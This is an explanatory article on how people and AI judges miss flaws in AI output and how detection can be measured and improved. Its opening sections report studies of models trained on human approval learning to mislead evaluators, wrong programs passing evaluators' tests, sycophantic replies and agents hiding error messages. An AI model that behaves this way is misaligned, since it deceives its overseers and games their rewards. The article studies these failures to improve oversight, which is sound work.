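Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs barely rose. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. A majority vote would make errors even more likely on any answer that fools most people.

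The programs show how this can happen. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. The programs written after training also had a more tangled structure, so evaluators depended even more on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

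In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages so short that, by an AI model's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the passage, so training could only teach the model to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

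Wen's team replied in an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage stands in for people who have no time to read it.

People who had the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers from a model trained to be persuasive. The critique does not undermine that measurement, but it does cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such a model. The two sets of results also fit together quite well, since the model became persuasive when its rewards could not depend on the passage and more accurate when they could. In terms of the model above, the outcome depends on the detection rate of the person or system supplying the reward.

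Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' approval has misled people in real products. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case. Lambert cites an exchange in which a user seemed to claim to be God, and the model replied that the user was "stepping into something very big".

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Judges cannot see some flaws at all. For example, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show the user only a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a judge compares two records of what an agent did, forms a belief about what happened in each, and chooses based on the value they expect, following the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on these choices favours whatever behaviour looks best to the judge.

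Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. In a version with invented numbers, the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user will not know to fix it. An agent that leaves errors visible earns 1 point on average, and an agent that hides them earns 0. When an error is hidden, however, the judge sees a log that doesn't mention the installation. If the judge thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent never tried to install the software (worth 0) and a 10% chance that it hid a failure, the judge will value the log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to earn an average of (6 − 0.6)/2, or 2.7 points, and training will favour it. To prevent this, the judge would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds when it sees such a log.

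The general result uses two kinds of error: overestimation, the amount by which an agent's work looks better than it is, and underestimation, the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues assume that what happened completely determines what the judge sees, and that no behaviour both looks best and is best. They prove that the trained agent must then show at least one of two faults compared with an ideal agent. One is deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better overall while the judge overestimates its work more. The other is overjustification, in which the agent does the task less well in order to reduce underestimation. For example, a student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

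One possible remedy is to correct for what the judge could not see. Lang and colleagues show that this works only sometimes, even if the developer knows exactly what the judge believes and has unlimited comparisons. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off, so the judge's choices give only an average value for the two cases, however many comparisons are collected. Correcting for the judge's beliefs produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. In the fourth, the agent continued to hide errors.

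Asking for scores would not help here, because a score based on the same log depends on the same beliefs.

### Experts checking the work of current systems

Recent studies suggest that experts often see flaws in AI output, though how often depends heavily on the flaw. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors overall, with the rate rising from 29% when the rating was off by two points to 41% at three points and 55% at four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. All these detection rates are well above the example's 17% threshold, but the false alarms would reduce the advantage of averaging scores.

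A flaw that adds something false may be easier to catch than one that leaves something out. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited AI drafts of hospital discharge notes. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received, and all but the least experienced physician removed this. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions. Most were probably minor, because 21 of 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases left out the same items. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, explains that omissions are hard to spot because the reader must notice what is missing. The review also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so even imperfect checking can be very worthwhile.

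Seeing a wrong answer first can also change what an expert concludes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and kept the first ten correct to build trust, so real systems may mislead people less. But anyone judging an AI answer is in a similar position, because they read it before working out their own. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

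Knowledgeable judges also sometimes see a flaw where there is none. In *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded AI solutions to research-level problems from 0 to 3, and two graders gave the same grade 56.2% of the time. Some second graders had marked a solution as wrong because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed and applied. The researchers expected the people who had set the problems to make this mistake less often, because they knew the area better. A low score from one judge on a difficult technical answer may therefore reflect either a flaw in the answer or a gap in the judge's knowledge.

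### Measuring the detection rate with planted flaws

Since detection rates vary so much, a developer needs to measure them for the judges and answers at hand. The basic tool is a matched pair: two versions of an answer that differ only in the flaw. In Chambers and Cunningham's study, the same volunteer copied out both versions of most scripts, so that a change in handwriting could not explain a change in ranking. For the date functions, the developer could write a second version of B that handles century years correctly and keeps all the comments and examples. Some judges would compare A with the flawed B, and others with the repaired B. Each judge should see only one of these comparisons, mixed in with ordinary work, and should not know that it is a test.

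The choices alone are enough to estimate both β and the detection rate, d. The share of judges who choose A over the repaired B is an estimate of ½ − β. If that share is 40%, and 46% choose A over the flawed B, then d is (0.46 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 10%. However, small errors in the two shares produce a large error in d. Estimating d to within 10 percentage points this way would take about 470 judgments of each pair.

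It is much cheaper to ask judges, after they have chosen, to point out anything wrong with either answer. A judge who identifies the planted flaw has detected it, so d is a simple proportion. For 95% confidence and a margin of 10 percentage points, the number of trials needed is at most:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96

The developer has to ask judges about errors after they choose, because the question makes them look for errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), telling two AI reviewers to verify the work raised their detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. The developer should also count how often judges report serious faults in the repaired version and in A, which gives the rate of false alarms.

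The figure of 96 assumes independent trials. If 12 judges see eight flaws each, each judge's results will tend to be correlated, because some judges are more careful than others. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 96 trials give only as much information as about 56 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 13 percentage points. If every trial uses the same flaw, the result applies only to that flaw. A wide range of flaws is better, but the average detection rate can mislead. A rate of 30% could mean that every flaw has a moderate chance of discovery, or that judges always see three flaws in ten and never see the other seven. More votes would help in the first case but would do harm for most of the flaws in the second. The developer should therefore report results by type of flaw.

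Planted flaws also need to resemble the ones that the AI system produces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors often do not look like human errors, and that training on human approval removes the kinds that reviewers would easily catch. Mistakes inserted by hand may therefore be too easy to catch. Wen and colleagues found this kind of difference when they tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than chance at spotting the incorrect programs that resulted from Wen and colleagues' own training.

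One way to get realistic flaws is to have specialists review a sample of the system's answers, with no time limit, and repair each flaw they find. The original and repaired answers form a matched pair. The collection in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes errors that few people would think to plant, such as an AI reviewer that misquoted a scientific paper and then criticised the paper for the misquotation. But the specialists will have missed some flaws, probably the most obscure ones, so a detection rate measured this way is likely to be too high.

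The set should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely this mix of errors matches the mix in real papers. The same is true of most planted-flaw tests.

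Suppose 10 of 96 judges find a certain kind of flaw. The true detection rate is then probably between about 4% and 17%. If β is 0.1, nearly all of that range is below the detection rate at which a majority starts to favour the sound answer. The developer should spend money on making the flaw easier to see or on finding judges who know where to look, rather than on more votes from the same kind of judge.

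## Making flaws easier to see: side-by-side display, references and marked errors

A developer who has measured a low detection rate can try to raise it by changing what judges see. The simplest change is to show both answers together, as pairwise judgment already does. But a second answer can draw attention to a flaw or away from it.

In the example of the two date functions, A has a condition involving 100 and 400 that B lacks. A judge who has never thought about century years can see that the functions follow different rules, and may look up which one is right. Seeing B alone would not prompt that check. But the judge also has two pieces of code to read and may spend less time on each. B's comments and worked examples may also look more impressive next to A's bare code.

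In the missed-flaw model, the first effect raises the detection rate and the second raises polish bias (β). Suppose that with separate viewing 20% of judges notice the flaw and β is 0.1, so 52% of judges favour the sound answer. If showing the answers together raised the detection rate to 30% but also raised β to 0.2, that share would fall to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51%, even though more judges would notice the flaw.

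### Values that mean little on their own

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, studied how a second item changes people's judgment of the first by asking 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some students priced two dictionaries together, while others saw only one.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when seen alone | $24 | $20 |
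| Average price when seen together | $19 | $27 |

Students who saw one dictionary could not tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but they knew that a torn cover was bad. Students who saw both could see that one had twice as many entries as the other. The gap between the two prices in the first row could be due to chance, but a second experiment produced a clearer reversal. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 a year to a programmer with high grades and little experience, and $26,800 to one with lower grades and much more experience. Students who saw both offered the experienced programmer more ($33,200 against $31,200).

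Hsee's explanation is that comparison mostly helps people judge attributes that are hard to evaluate alone, where they cannot tell how good a value is without something to compare it with. It helps little with easy attributes, such as whether a cover is torn. In AI answers, fluency and neat formatting are probably easy to judge alone, while the completeness of a summary is hard. If so, comparison should shift judges' attention from polish towards substance. It may especially help them notice omissions, since a point in only one summary shows what the other left out.

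When people judge answers separately, they can even score one lower because it contains more. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. A long answer with one visible slip might similarly score below a shorter answer that covers less.

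However, these experiments gave participants the relevant facts. The questionnaire stated the number of entries, and students only had to decide how much to value it. A judge of the date functions first has to discover that B miscounts, and a second answer helps with that only if it makes the difference visible.

Judges may not need a second answer if they know what range of quality to expect. In another of Hsee's experiments, described in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), students priced two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Students who saw only one player offered $212 for the clearer one and $256 for the one that held more discs, while those who saw both offered $228 and $204. Other students learned that distortion usually ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Among them, those who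 saw only one player still offered more for the clearer one, with average prices of $222 and $177.

Hsee and colleagues also asked 294 students to rate an applicant whose exam score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Students who knew nothing about the exam rated the applicant with the lowest score 5.1 out of 10 on average and the one with the highest score 5.8. Among students who knew the best and worst scores, the average ratings ran from 3.0 to 8.3. Benchmark essays give raters the same kind of information.

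Comparison can also mislead. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose between options side by side and then experience only one. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either joint or separate judgment is reliable. Chatbot users usually see one answer, so a slight difference in tone that decides a comparison may not matter to them. A hidden error matters whether or not they notice it. The lease calculation, for example, is wrong even for a tenant who never sees function A.

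### Stories rated alone and together

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) directly tested how seeing a second story affects ratings. The study used 200 story prompts, each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often strayed from the prompt. Three crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Some workers saw one story at a time, and others saw both stories for a prompt. Three English teachers also rated all the stories separately, the human ones first and GPT-2's a week later.

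| Raters and display | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, both stories | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

(The ranges come from three groups of workers who rated the human stories on different days.)

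Crowdworkers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's. When they saw both together, they gave GPT-2 much lower marks for relevance and coherence. Their marks for grammar remained almost identical (3.83 and 3.82), which suggests they weren't exaggerating every contrast. The teachers also found little difference in grammar and a large one in relevance, so seeing the stories together seems to have helped the workers notice a real fault.

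Showing workers both stories improved averages over hundreds of ratings, but individual ratings were still very unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from −0.04 to 0.20 among workers who saw both stories. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who rushed, typically spending less than 40 seconds on a story and four questions about it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that crowdworkers tend to judge a text's form rather than its content.

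The teachers saw the difference without a second story, perhaps because practice gave them their own standard. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two. The teachers still thought seeing the stories together would have made rating easier. They cost about 30% more than the crowdworkers ($187.50 against $144 for 200 stories), which seems well worth paying.

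The second text in this experiment was usually better, so it served as a reference. Showing workers two GPT-2 stories that ignored the prompt would probably have helped them much less.

### Marking errors in one translation or two

Researchers in machine translation go beyond showing judges two texts and ask them to mark the errors they find. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) helped establish this practice by showing that crowdworkers' scores for translations correlated poorly with the errors professionals marked. In this method, a professional translator highlights each error, names its type and labels it major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a score.

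*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three procedures, in which professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two shown together, or compared two without marking anything. The same three people judged each translation under all three procedures.

| Measure | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, choice only |
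|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Consistent marking of shared errors, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Consistent marking of shared errors, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Consistent marking means that when two translations contain the same error, the annotator marks it in both. Annotators who viewed the translations separately often penalised one system for an error and overlooked the same error in the other, creating a false difference between them. This probably explains why separate marking produced so few ties. For English to German, judges also agreed more when they marked errors in both translations than when they only chose the better one, perhaps because they had specific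 errors to compare.

The choice of procedure mattered less for ranking whole systems. All three produced the same winner in nine of ten pairs of systems, and the disagreement in the tenth could have been due to chance. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing without marks costs about a third less than marking errors in single translations, so it may be enough when a developer only needs to know which system is better on average.

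There is some evidence that the second translation helped annotators find errors. In the Chinese-to-English texts, they marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations. They had previously put some of these errors in another category, such as style, but a review of 50 passages found many that they had not marked at all. The English-to-German texts showed no similar change. The annotators had done the separate marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so extra practice may have contributed.

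A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in Japanese translations and score each one from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on the screen. Showing three translations instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two people's scores from 20.0 to 17.0 points. But the translators also marked fewer errors. They marked 1.9 per passage with one translation on the screen, 1.3 with two and 1.5 with three.

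These texts had no planted errors, so the missing marks could have been real errors or false alarms. All ten systems received higher average scores when annotators saw three translations, which fits either explanation. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found a related pattern when AI models did the marking. When the models saw two translations instead of one, they ranked them as well or better and made fewer false marks, but missed more of the errors. This suggests that a second text can make comparisons more consistent but leave less attention for each text.

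Better instructions were more promising. In a smaller trial, Zouhar and colleagues still showed one translation at a time but gave annotators clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale that described each level. The annotators marked 3.5 errors per passage instead of 2.8, and their scores differed less (13.4 points against 15.9), although the work took 11% longer. Some of the extra marks may be false alarms, but the closer agreement makes it unlikely that people were just marking more at random.

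### Listening for defects at the edge of hearing

Audio engineers faced a similar problem when compressed music became hard to tell from the original. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets technical standards, recommends a test called BS.1116 for such cases. According to the ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), the test is for defects so small that listeners would miss them without strictly controlled conditions.

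The organisers recruit only people who are expert at hearing small defects. Before the test, the listeners train together, preferably in groups of about three. They hear the material they will grade and discuss the defects they notice. ITU reports that this training can turn some people who start with low ability into experts for the purposes of the test.

In each trial, one listener has three recordings, A, B and C. A is always the original. Either B or C is a repeat of the original, called the hidden reference, and the other is the compressed version. The listener can switch between the recordings at any time, with a transition of about 40 milliseconds, because people's memory for sound is unreliable over longer periods. The listener compares B and C with A and grades each from 5.0 (no perceptible defect) to 1.0 (very annoying). A session has 10 to 15 trials and lasts no more than 30 minutes,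 followed by a break at least as long.

The method combines comparison, which makes the defect easier to hear, with absolute scores, which record how bad it is. The hidden reference also makes every trial a test of the listener. Someone who can't hear the defect but has to give different grades will grade the original lower about half the time, and has less than a 2% chance of grading it higher in at least 12 of 15 trials.

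Organisers can use these results to remove listeners who could not hear the defects, but ITU advises caution because people differ in which defects they can hear. ITU calls it "never justifiable" to remove people because their grades differ from the average. A misfit statistic might exclude the lone programmer who tests century years, and this rule would prevent that.

### Magnifying compression artefacts

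The JPEG committee, which develops image compression standards, went further by making the defects themselves larger. Its earlier AIC-2 standard included a test in which a compressed image alternated with the original, so that any difference appeared as flicker. As *JPEG AIC2026* (2026) explains, that test showed whether people could tell the images apart but did not measure quality. The newer AIC-3 standard does both, with a method that builds on *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021), which tested enlargement, amplification and flicker alone and in combination.

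*Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers compress each image to several levels. In one study that *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) describes, these ran from about 0.25 to 2.5 just-noticeable differences, where one such difference is roughly the smallest that people can reliably see.
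2. They enlarge the image to twice its size, if necessary by cropping it first.
3. They double the difference between each pixel and the original. If compression changed a brightness value from 120 to 123, the amplified version has 126.
4. Observers see two compressed versions side by side, each alternating with the original every tenth of a second.
5. Observers choose the version that flickers more, or answer "not sure". *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) explains that analysts split the "not sure" answers equally between the two sides.
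6. Observers also compare images without any magnification, and can switch between each compressed image and the original.

The last step is necessary because strong flicker under magnification does not show how bad an image looks in normal use. Magnified comparisons reveal small differences, but ordinary comparisons define the quality scale the researchers want to estimate. AI developers could likewise help judges find a flaw, then ask them how much it would matter to a user.

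### What has no counterpart in text

Both methods depend on an original that the compressed version is supposed to match, so BS.1116 treats any audible difference from the original as a defect. But two good answers to a question may differ in almost every sentence, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is flawed. Software can line up two images pixel by pixel and double the differences, but no similar operation makes a mistake in an argument easier to see. Readers also can't switch between two long reports fast enough to compare them from short-term memory.

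Some AI tasks start from an original, such as the source text for a translation, the document to be summarised, or the earlier version of code being changed. Software can highlight the lines of code that changed, but the judge still has to decide whether the changes are correct.

A suitable input can also magnify an error in code. If a tester uses function B to count the days from 1 January 1600 to 1 January 2400, the result is six days too high, because the function wrongly adds a leap day in 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300. As with the magnified images, the size of this error does not show how much it would matter in ordinary use, and it would not affect an app that schedules meetings for next month.

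### References, tests and checklists

A trusted reference answer helps a judge of AI text somewhat as recording A helps a listener. If both date functions wrongly treated every fourth year as a leap year, a correct third function would differ from both. The human stories in Karpinska's experiment seem to have helped crowdworkers in this way. A reference takes expert time to prepare, and any mistake in it may lead judges to reject correct answers. Judges may also mark an answer down for solving the problem differently from the reference, so the instructions should specify which differences matter.

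Tests that a computer can run are better still when the task allows them, because comments and confident wording do not affect the result. Their value depends on which cases they cover. If a program draws two dates at random from the years 2000 to 2030 and compares B's answer with that of a reliable calendar library, B will pass even a million tests. If the dates run from 2000 to 2199, the two dates will fall on opposite sides of the missing leap day in 2100 about half the time, so ten tests would miss the error only about once in a thousand attempts. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' pilot wrote only a few simple tests. Developers can avoid this by having a specialist write the tests once for all judges.

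For tasks without runnable tests, a checklist can direct attention to likely flaws. An item such as "Does the function handle 1900, 2000 and 2100 correctly?" prompts every judge to check something that only a few would have thought of alone. The improvement from Zouhar and colleagues' guidelines and tutorial suggests that even fairly general guidance can help. A checklist helps only with flaws that its writer anticipated, and judges who concentrate on the listed items may pay less attention to everything else. The developer can test for this by planting both listed and unlisted flaws.

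Training could also make flaws easier to see. BS.1116 has listeners practise on the defects before they grade anything, and an AI developer could show judges examples of flaws from earlier answers. The developer could then mix in unlabelled repaired answers to serve as the hidden reference. These would show which judges can find the flaws and which report problems everywhere.

### A second look and a model's critique

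Even professionals miss errors on a first reading. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave translators texts with errors already marked and let them delete, change or add marks. When translators reviewed their own earlier marks, they deleted about 10% of them and added 30% more in Chinese-to-English texts and 41% more in English-to-German ones. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they added 55% to 59% more. Agreement between separate groups of annotators improved after the second pass, so many of the new marks probably identified real errors.

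A model can make the first set of marks. Riley and colleagues used two older systems, based on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which found far fewer errors than people did. Translators who started from these marks still usually agreed more closely with the carefully reviewed annotations than translators who started without any, and they took slightly less time.

Judges may trust the error marks they are given even when the marks are wrong. To measure this, Riley and colleagues added false error marks to some texts. On average, translators left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in English-to-German ones. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. Developers can therefore plant false marks to find judges who accept a model's marks without question.

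Error marks are also noisy. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between two rounds of human marking was only 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement about which passages had no errors was 0.18. If one judge marks no errors, that is therefore weak evidence that an answer is sound.

A written critique can explain a flaw as well as locate it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to describe problems in code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred a model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code.

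The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead a judge who would otherwise have been right. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. Current models would probably find more of the errors in that code, but the answers they check may contain subtler mistakes.

How much false alarms matter depends on how common real flaws are. Consider first a pair with one flawed answer, where the detection rate is 10% and β is 0.1, so that a judge chooses correctly 46% of the time. A critique that raises the detection rate to 50% increases this to 70%. If the critic also invents an equally serious fault in the sound answer one time in five, and judges always believe it, the figure is still about 61%. (This assumes that judges who see a fault in both answers choose at random.)

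The result is very different if the developer uses the same critic to screen single answers, of which only 5 in 100 have a serious flaw. The critic finds two or three of the five flawed answers but also reports faults in 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only about one report in nine is correct. Even if judges dismiss three quarters of the false reports, they will reject more sound answers than flawed ones.

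Judges therefore need a quick way to check each claim. If a critic says that B counts 29 days in February 2100, a judge can run the code and confirm the bug, or dismiss it as invented, in about a minute. A general claim that B's date logic is unreliable is hard to confirm. Developers can ask the critic to include a failing input, a quotation from the source or a specific calculation with every claim.

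### Flaws that both answers share

Side-by-side display is least helpful when both answers contain the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to prompt a check. Two answers that agree may even reassure the judge. The other aids bring in information from outside the pair, or make the judge examine each answer separately:

| Aid | Can it reveal a shared flaw? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A second answer with the same flaw | Rarely | Agreement looks like confirmation |
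| Trusted reference answer | Yes, if the reference is correct on that point | Judges penalise harmless differences |
| Runnable tests | Yes, if a test covers the case | Narrow tests or wrong expected results |
| Checklist | Yes, if it lists the flaw | Judges overlook unlisted flaws |
| Marking errors before choosing | Yes, if the judge notices it in either answer | Missed errors and false marks |
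| Model-written critique | Yes, unless the critic makes the same mistake | Invented flaws |

Marking errors in both answers at once has an advantage here, though it takes more attention. In Song and colleagues' experiment, annotators who found an error in one translation were much more likely to mark the same error in the other if both were on the screen. A critic from the same family as the model that wrote the answers may be a poor choice, because it may share that model's errors about the calendar.

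A choice between two answers cannot record a flaw that both share, so the developer also needs to ask raters to mark errors or score each answer, or at least let them reject both.

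## Using a model as the judge: which format its errors favour

Language models can do any of these judging tasks, from choosing between two answers to marking the errors in each. Many preference labels now come from models, which work faster than people and cost far less. The choice between scoring and comparing still matters, because a model with a consistent bias will repeat it across a whole dataset.

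### Asking for a score or a choice

To get a score, a developer writes a prompt containing the user's request, one answer, the criteria and the scale. To get a choice, the developer puts both answers in the prompt, labels them A and B, and asks for A, B or a tie. In either format, the model can write its reasoning first. Some developers average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 5 a probability of 60% and 4 a probability of 40%, they record 4.6. Similar answers then tie less often.

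A model's choice often depends on the order of the answers. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, had five models compare student essays, and one small model, Mistral-7B, gave inconsistent verdicts on 51.4% of pairs when the order changed. Order changes more verdicts when the answers are close in quality. Suppose that coming first adds 1 logit to an answer's apparent quality. If A is 0.4 logits better than B, A will win 80% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. If A is 3 logits better, the figures are 98% and 88%.

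Developers can deal with a judge's bias towards answers in one position by running every pair in both orders. Shibata and Miyamura kept a verdict only if it was the same both times, and counted contradictions as ties. Putting the answers in random order takes only one run per pair and stops the bias from favouring one system on average, but it doesn't correct individual labels.

Judging each pair in both orders does not help with biases that don't depend on position. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists two of these, preferences for longer answers and for the model's own writing, among the known faults of pairwise judges.

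### Why repeated runs are not independent judges

Averaging 100 runs of one model on the same pair removes the random part of the model's error, but leaves any mistake it makes every time. Among people, a detection rate of 10% may mean that one judge in ten knows about century years. But if a model does not check them, 100 runs may not contain a single objection.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a verdict can be peculiar to one model. For each of 256 personal problems, one judge, Gemma, picked from 64 replies the one whose approach was closest to a human adviser's. When a second judge, Qwen, scored the same picks, the improvement was only 28% as large as it was by Gemma's scores. When Gemma picked replies for their general quality, the figure was 56%. Running Gemma again would mostly have confirmed its own picks.

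Using several different models is better, but they can share errors. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study of Thai bar-exam answers in which the examiners disagreed on a point the grading rules left open. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that fit or nearly fit the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible.

Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, have several models judge each pair in both orders. They count a win only if enough of the models agree, with a threshold set anywhere from half to all of them, and treat other pairs as draws. With five models, ranking 20 answers this way takes 1,900 runs (20 × 19 × 5). A strict threshold removes many doubtful labels, but not errors that all five models make.

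### Where comparison helped

A model can grade answers better when it sees two together, even if nobody asks it to choose between them. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of AI answers in 47 language varieties and had eight models grade them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and local accuracy. The models graded the answers either one at a time or both in the same prompt. The researchers then used each model's grades to infer which answer it preferred.

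Showing GPT-4.1 both answers raised the share of pairs it judged correctly, as a win, loss or tie, from 41.7% to 59.2%. Its macro-F1, a measure of correct grading that counts all five grades equally, rose from 32.2 to 38.5 out of 100. All eight models improved on both measures. Giving GPT-4.1 three graded examples instead raised the share of pairs it judged correctly by only 2.3 points.

The correct grade was an expert's if there was one, and otherwise the average of grades from at least three native speakers. But the native speakers had graded the two answers side by side. A model that did the same may have matched any contrast effects in their grades, so the gain in true accuracy could be smaller than it looks.

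Kumar and colleagues had two models judge six replies to each of 300 personal problems on how comforting or challenging they were, and on how well they supported the person's own choices and a realistic view of the situation. When the models scored each reply separately, they agreed 74.6% of the time on which of two replies was closer to a human adviser's approach. When they compared each reply with the human adviser's reply as a fixed reference, in both orders, they agreed 87.7% of the time. The researchers estimated that a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven judgments per reply with separate scores and 1.6 with comparisons.

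These figures measure agreement between two models, not accuracy. The researchers also compared the models' judgments with rankings by people who said they had experience giving advice. Comparative judgments matched the majority's ranking 73% of the time, and separate scores matched it 63% to 69% of the time, so the gain in accuracy, at 4 to 10 points, was smaller than the gain in agreement. Both models also predicted that one newly trained adviser would give less harmful advice than the original, but human raters thought its advice was more harmful.

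Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Elo-Evolve* that scoring is 4.5 times as noisy as comparison. Experts rated 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and the model Qwen3-14B then scored the pieces and compared pairs of them. It chose the higher-rated piece 55.1% of the time when the experts' ratings were one point apart, 63.5% at two points and 64.4% at three. Accuracy fell to 56.2% at four points, the largest possible gap, though this is based on only 53 pairs.

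To calculate the noise in the model's scores, the researchers fitted a line relating them to the experts' ratings. The line's slope was 0.028, meaning that the model's score rose by only 0.028 points, on average, for each additional point from the experts. Dividing the scatter around the line by this slope gave a noise level of 35.65. This is about 4.5 times the noise level of the comparisons at a gap of one point, which was 7.85.

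The noise ratio is very uncertain because the slope is nearly zero. The experts' ratings explained only 0.3% of the variation in the model's scores, and with 1,086 pieces the true slope could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.06. The noise ratio would be infinite at zero and about 2 at the upper end. The difference in accuracy is also much less impressive than the ratio. At a gap of one point, a noise level of 35.65 means that scores would put two pieces in the right order about 51% of the time, while pairwise comparisons would do so 55% of the time.

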